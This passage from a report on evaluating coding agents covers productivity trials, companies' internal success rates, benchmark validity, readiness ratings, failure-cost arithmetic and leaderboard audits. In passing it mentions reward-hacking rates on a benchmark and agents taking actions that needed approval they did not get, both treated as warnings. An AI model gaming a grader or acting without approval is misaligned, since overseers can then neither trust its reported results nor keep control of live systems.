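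The evidence favours starting with a single agent and adding sub-agents only for large tasks that divide cleanly. For agents with different owners, it is still unknown how large the penalty is in a realistic approval process. Measuring it would require repairing the faults in *SWE-Team-Bench*, running it repeatedly, and comparing the results with those of a single agent that has all the owners' information and permissions.

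## From a score to a judgement of readiness

A manager deciding whether to give an agent variant real work needs to know more than its capability score, including how much time it will save and how much harm its failures will do. Some researchers have tried to measure time savings directly by comparing how long developers take to do their ordinary work with and without AI.

### METR's productivity trials

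*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial of this kind. Sixteen developers listed 246 bug fixes, features and other tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The times they reported included work on any changes that reviewers asked for.

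Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Before the trial, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

The slowdown is a poor guide to late 2026, because those models are long out of date and few developers know their projects that well. The mistaken beliefs matter more today, because a team that only asks its developers whether an agent saves time may get the wrong answer, even about the direction of the effect.

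METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results, published in February (METR, 2026), cover more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include the possibility of no effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

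Leaving out a single task like that can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total for all ten from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If the developer withholds the tenth task from the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

Developers who used agents also found it hard to tell how long each task had taken, because they often worked on something else while they waited. METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, trials with fixed tasks, and trials in which each developer either always or never uses AI. The last design would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit the rules, but even more of them might refuse to join.

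METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models probably do speed developers up. That is plausible, since the people and tasks missing from the data are the ones AI should help most, but the data can't show how large the speed-up is. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) gives speed-ups of 5% to 25% for different tasks and developers, compared with about 6% overall. It uses some assumptions that favour large speed-ups, to see how large an effect the missing people and tasks might conceal.

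Counting code gives much bigger numbers. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before. If Anthropic's agents write longer code than necessary, as agents did on LoopsBench, part of the eightfold increase would be lines that add no functionality.

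### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies can also count how often their own staff's agents finish a job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how many of the tasks that its researchers delegated were completed without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Delegated work | Period in 2026 | Completed without human help |
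|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March → October | 23% → 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March → October | 13% → 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | August to mid-October | 25% |

The last two rows are the most useful for judging readiness. Within one company, agents were more than three times as likely to complete one kind of work as another, so a single success rate would mislead both teams. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the 25% figure as a 75% failure rate, but that 75% presumably includes tasks that agents finished with some help.

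The improvement since March is harder to interpret. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. In principle, that alone could produce the whole rise. If agents always completed 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, increasing the share of easy tasks from 26% to 72% of delegated tasks would double the overall success rate from 23% to 46%.

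The success charts in OpenAI's September report left out uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 30 fail and 30 are uncertain, such a chart shows a success rate of 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The Rundown AI also reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed a person to step in.

OpenAI's researchers value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to them for three months. But the question was hypothetical, and the developers in METR's first trial had also been confident that AI was helping.

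### Do higher scores lead to more finished work?

Unlike these studies, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compares benchmark scores with results at work. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. The same people were therefore working on the same projects with a lower-scoring model, and they hadn't chosen when to switch.

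Hua followed the public pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users and compared them with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

Hua also looked at 1,208 developers who switched to a newer Claude model at one of five upgrades in 2026. Their merge rate fell by an estimated 0.9 points, with an interval from a 1.9-point fall to a 0.2-point rise. In the six upgrades with scores for both models, the newer model scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, but the interval runs from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more.

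The merge rate had little room to rise, though, because developers who were about to switch already got 94.5% of their pull requests merged in the week before an upgrade. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, pull request authors did about 95% of the merging themselves, and 90% of the pull requests had no approval from any other account. A merge in these data therefore mostly shows that the developer was willing to keep the code.

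The weekly count has no such ceiling, but a gain of 10% is within its margin of error. Developers with a better model may also attempt larger changes, and each pull request counts as one whatever its size. Hua's title therefore claims more than the results support. The results are still a good reason not to assume that an 11-point lead on SWE-bench Pro will make a team merge noticeably more changes.

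A measurement's predictive validity is its ability to forecast a related outcome. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, examined nine benchmarks that AI companies had used to present GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They found an explicit statement of the ability being measured for only two of the nine. They argue that nobody should read a pass rate as a measure of broad engineering skill without further evidence, such as evidence that it predicts results elsewhere. They did not systematically check whether the benchmarks' makers have such further evidence.

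Results also depend on where the agent works. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) studied how long agents' pull requests waited until somebody merged or closed them. Differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in waiting time, after Russo allowed for the agent, the size of the change and the repository's visible features. Repositories differed more in waiting times and rejections for agents' pull requests than for people's.

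The data end in July 2025, and a long wait may reflect a busy maintainer rather than bad code. Russo also didn't test whether a trial in one's own repository predicts later results better than a public benchmark does. But the study suggests that an average over thousands of other people's projects leaves out much of what will happen in one's own.

### What "readiness" ratings rate

Several companies publish what they call a readiness score. Factory's *Agent Readiness* is the most detailed. It rates a code repository on five levels, from "functional" to "autonomous", using criteria in nine areas, including testing, documentation and security. The criteria include whether the repository has unit tests, written instructions for agents and protection against unreviewed changes. A repository moves up a level when it meets 80% of the criteria for its current level.

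Factory, which makes the coding agent Droid, argues in *Introducing Agent Readiness* (2026) that teams often blame the model for uneven results when the codebase is at fault. The argument is reasonable, since an agent can't check its work with tests that don't exist, but Factory gives no data showing that agents succeed more often in repositories at higher readiness levels. A convincing test would run the same agent on similar tasks in a repository before and after its owners fixed the failed criteria.

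The 80% rule can also hide an important gap. If a level had five criteria, a repository could meet four and move up without any unit tests. The rating for a whole organisation hides more, because Factory averages the levels of the organisation's repositories. An online shop with a level 5 repository for its help pages and a level 1 repository for its billing code would be rated level 3, although neither repository is at that level.

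| Rating | What it rates | How it works | Evidence that it predicts success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory's Agent Readiness | A codebase, and by averaging an organisation | Criteria in nine areas, five levels | None given |
| Larridin's Agent Readiness | A codebase | 84 yes-or-no checks in nine categories, five levels | A stated reason for each check |
| GitLab's plan readiness score | An agent's written plan for a task | Not yet decided | Not possible yet |

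Larridin (2026) uses much the same approach as Factory. Its documentation gives reasons why each check should matter to an agent, but these reasons are not measurements of the check's effect. GitLab's *Plan readiness scoring* describes a planned feature that would assess whether an agent's plan is complete enough for the agent to start work. GitLab has not settled which signals to use.

These ratings assess repositories without testing an agent, so they are best used as lists of repairs to make before a trial. A repository at the top level can still be a bad place for an unsupervised agent if a mistake there would do serious damage.

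### The cost of failure

An invented example shows how mistakes that take a long time to fix change the decision. A task takes a developer 120 minutes by hand. If an agent does it, the developer spends 20 minutes reviewing the result and catches 80% of failures. After catching a failure, the developer does the task by hand, which takes another 120 minutes. A missed failure leads to 600 minutes of repairs and apologies later.

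expected cost = review time + failure rate × (share caught × cost if caught + share missed × cost if missed)

A failure adds an average of 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 600 = 216 minutes. At a 70% success rate, the expected time is 20 + 0.3 × 216, or about 85 minutes, which saves 35 minutes compared with doing the task by hand. At 50%, it is 20 + 0.5 × 216 = 128 minutes, which is 8 minutes longer than doing it by hand. The two methods take the same time at a success rate of about 54%.

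That threshold belongs to the job as much as to the agent:

| Situation | Cost at 50% success | At 70% | At 90% | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 128 min | 85 min | 42 min | 54% |
| 30 extra minutes of supervision | 158 min | 115 min | 72 min | 68% |
| Review catches only half of failures | 200 min | 128 min | 56 min | 72% |
| Nobody reviews the work | 300 min | 180 min | 60 min | 80% |
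| A missed failure costs 6,000 minutes | 668 min | 409 min | 150 min | 92% |

With the same 70% success rate, the agent is worth using in the first row but a serious liability in the last. OpenAI's figures show that the type of work can matter just as much. Using the times from the original example, the total would be about 65 minutes per task for an agent that succeeded 79% of the time and 182 minutes for one that succeeded 25% of the time.

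The supervision in the second row is easy to overlook. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026, *The Work Behind Delegation*) watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and identified seven stages of supervision. Besides reviewing, developers plan the task, monitor the agent, wait for it, correct it, fix some things by hand and update the instructions they keep for next time. A calculation that counts only review time therefore overstates the benefit of delegation, though by less if the developer can do something useful while waiting.

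The formula also assumes that a developer working alone never makes a mistake, which makes the agent look worse, and that reviewers never reject good work, which makes it look better. It leaves out the agent's fees. An average is also a poor guide when one failure could ruin the business, since a shop that loses all its orders can't make up the loss with many small savings.

A benchmark score also cannot simply replace the success rate. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. If that held for an agent with a 70% score, its success rate for this purpose would be 35%, and the expected time would be 160 minutes.

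### Reading one row of a leaderboard

On 28 October 2026, the Coding Agent Index of Artificial Analysis listed Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 at about 62 points and $11.42 per task. Suppose the online shop wants to use this product to fix bugs that customers report, with a developer reviewing every change. The shop could read the row in this order:

1. The variant is Claude Code with Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. If the shop's developers choose a lower setting to save money, they will be using a variant with a different score.
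2. The index was at version 2.0, so the shop can't compare this 62 with a version 2.1 row for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.
3. Of the three benchmarks behind the 62, only FrontierCode tests changes to an existing project, so the shop should look up that score separately.
4. With only a few hundred tasks, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the shop has no reason to prefer this row to one with 60 points.
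5. The verifier that matters most to the shop is FrontierCode's. Its criteria come from project maintainers, so they are closer to the shop's own review than tests alone would be.
6. Artificial Analysis publishes a reward-hacking rate for FrontierCode, and a high rate would be a warning about unsupervised work.
7. The cost assumes list prices per token, whereas many developers pay for a subscription. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, $11.42 is worth about 11 minutes, which would raise the expected cost in the original example from 85 minutes to 96.
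8. Artificial Analysis ran the test and sells none of the agents. But FrontierCode comes from Cognition, whose own product, Devin, is in the ranking.

The shop's work also differs from the test. Customers' complaints are vaguer than the benchmark's requests, some fixes need a change to the live database, and the accounts department knows things that are not in the repository. The row justifies putting Claude Code on a shortlist, but it contains no evidence about how the agent would handle these differences.

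A leaderboard with more than one score column needs extra care because the right score depends on how the agent's work will be used. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* ranks agents on 122 office and professional tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex passed 30.3% of them and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in Codex passed 29.5%, a difference of one task. On the partial-credit score, MiniMax led 58.9% to 48.4%. A user who would throw away unfinished work should treat the two as equal. Someone who plans to complete the work by hand might prefer MiniMax, although it took 50% longer and produced more than five times as many tokens.

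### A trial on one's own tasks

The number of tasks determines how much a local trial can show. For a success rate p and a 95% margin of error d, the number needed is roughly:

tasks = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

At a success rate of 70%, a margin of 10 points requires about 80 tasks. A margin of 5 points requires about 320, and a trial with only 20 tasks has a margin of 20 points. (Real-SWE, with ten tasks, shows how small a suite of real company work can be.)

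The break-even point determines how precise the trial has to be. In the original example, the agent has to succeed 54% of the time to break even. A result of 70% on 80 tasks puts the true rate between about 60% and 80%, which is enough to go ahead. The same result on 20 tasks isn't enough, because the true rate could be as low as 50% or as high as 90%.

The share of failures that reviewers catch is harder to estimate. An agent with a 70% success rate fails 24 of the 80 tasks, so an observed catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 16 points. For this agent, that uncertainty alone means the expected time could be anywhere from about 62 to 108 minutes. The shop could improve the estimate by slipping some faulty patches from earlier tests into the reviews.

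The choice of tasks is the easiest part to get wrong. The shop should draw them at random from recent requests, in their original wording, before anyone has decided which ones suit an agent. In METR's second trial, developers could hold tasks back, which biased the sample. If the code is public, choosing requests newer than the model avoids contamination. If the shop does four kinds of work, 80 tasks split evenly among them leave only 20 for each.

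A public benchmark can help fill gaps if its tasks resemble a team's own work. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) suggests comparing the kinds of code change behind a score with those the team makes. A team that mostly makes small repairs would then give little weight to a benchmark whose tasks involve adding new features.

Next, the shop should write down what counts as success before it sees any of the agent's work. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) describes PACE-Bench, which does this for mature company repositories. Experts check each task's acceptance criteria, which then stay fixed. When a task fails, engineers look at the evidence, improve the harness and rerun the unchanged tasks. This makes results from different months comparable, but if engineers keep adjusting the harness to the same tasks, its scores will eventually be higher than it would get on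 new ones. Keeping some tasks aside for a final check reduces this problem.

Many private tasks have no good tests. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an alternative in which an agent studies the repository and writes a list of criteria for each task, for about $0.25 per task. A model can then use the criteria to grade patches without running them. For a given task, patches that solve it tend to score higher than patches that don't. But the study doesn't establish that a score of 80 means twice as much of the work is done as a score of 40, so the method is better for choosing between two agents' patches than for estimating a success rate.

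The trial should use the same model, harness, effort setting and permissions as the real work, and record every input to the formula, including the minutes spent on each stage of supervision. These should be timed as they happen, because developers' later impressions are unreliable. The trial should also count actions that needed approval and didn't get it, because an agent can solve 70% of tasks and still be unfit for work that could affect a live database.

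Most of the cost is reviewers' time. At $11.42 per task, 80 attempts cost about $900, while 80 reviews of 20 minutes take almost 27 hours. A team that can't afford this can start with tasks where failure does little harm and review is already routine, and count each task as a trial result. It should repeat at least part of the trial whenever the vendor changes the model or the harness.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

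Local trials are expensive, so most buyers will still rely partly on published scores. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to have an audit trail. Each score should come with a record of how people checked the tasks and what they removed. The record should also list the details that hidden tests require but the instructions omit, the steps taken against contamination, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher should also report a separate score for that part.

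Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported at launch that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a benchmark called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not disclose the tasks or how they were checked. Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.7 on an internal coding test that compared the model only with its predecessor. Outsiders can't tell whether such gains come from better models, easier tasks or faulty grading.

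Missing information also hinders research. Berndt and colleagues had to leave FrontierCode out of their analysis of task details because its tasks are not public, and they left out FrontierSWE because its announcement contained too little information.

One good objection to the rule is that a full audit trail could spoil a private benchmark, since a list of the hidden requirements gives away part of each answer. Public suites don't have this problem because anyone can already read their tests. For private ones, an outside auditor could inspect the tasks and publish only totals, such as the share with unfair tests. Readers would then have to trust the auditor, but that is better than trusting a company to rank its own product.

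Audits are also slow and expensive. OpenAI's engineers did 1,430 reviews to check SWE-bench Pro, and Artificial Analysis has changed its index seven times since May. A small research group could not afford to check every version that thoroughly. Checking a random sample of 50 tasks would cost much less, and would still show whether about 5% or about 30% of a suite was broken.

The second score could mislead. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 had not solved consistently, so a subset made by removing the tasks it found faulty would keep every task that o3 had solved consistently, including any with tests that are too easy. This would favour o3 and models like it. To make a fair subset, auditors would need to check tasks that models pass as well as tasks that they fail.

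Finally, a well-audited score can still measure the wrong thing. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified and reorganises a team so that an agent can take over bug triage. An audit trail would have warned the director about contamination and unfair tests, but even a 70% free of both problems would not have justified the change. Triage means deciding which reports are urgent and who should deal with them, and SWE-bench Verified has no tasks of that kind.
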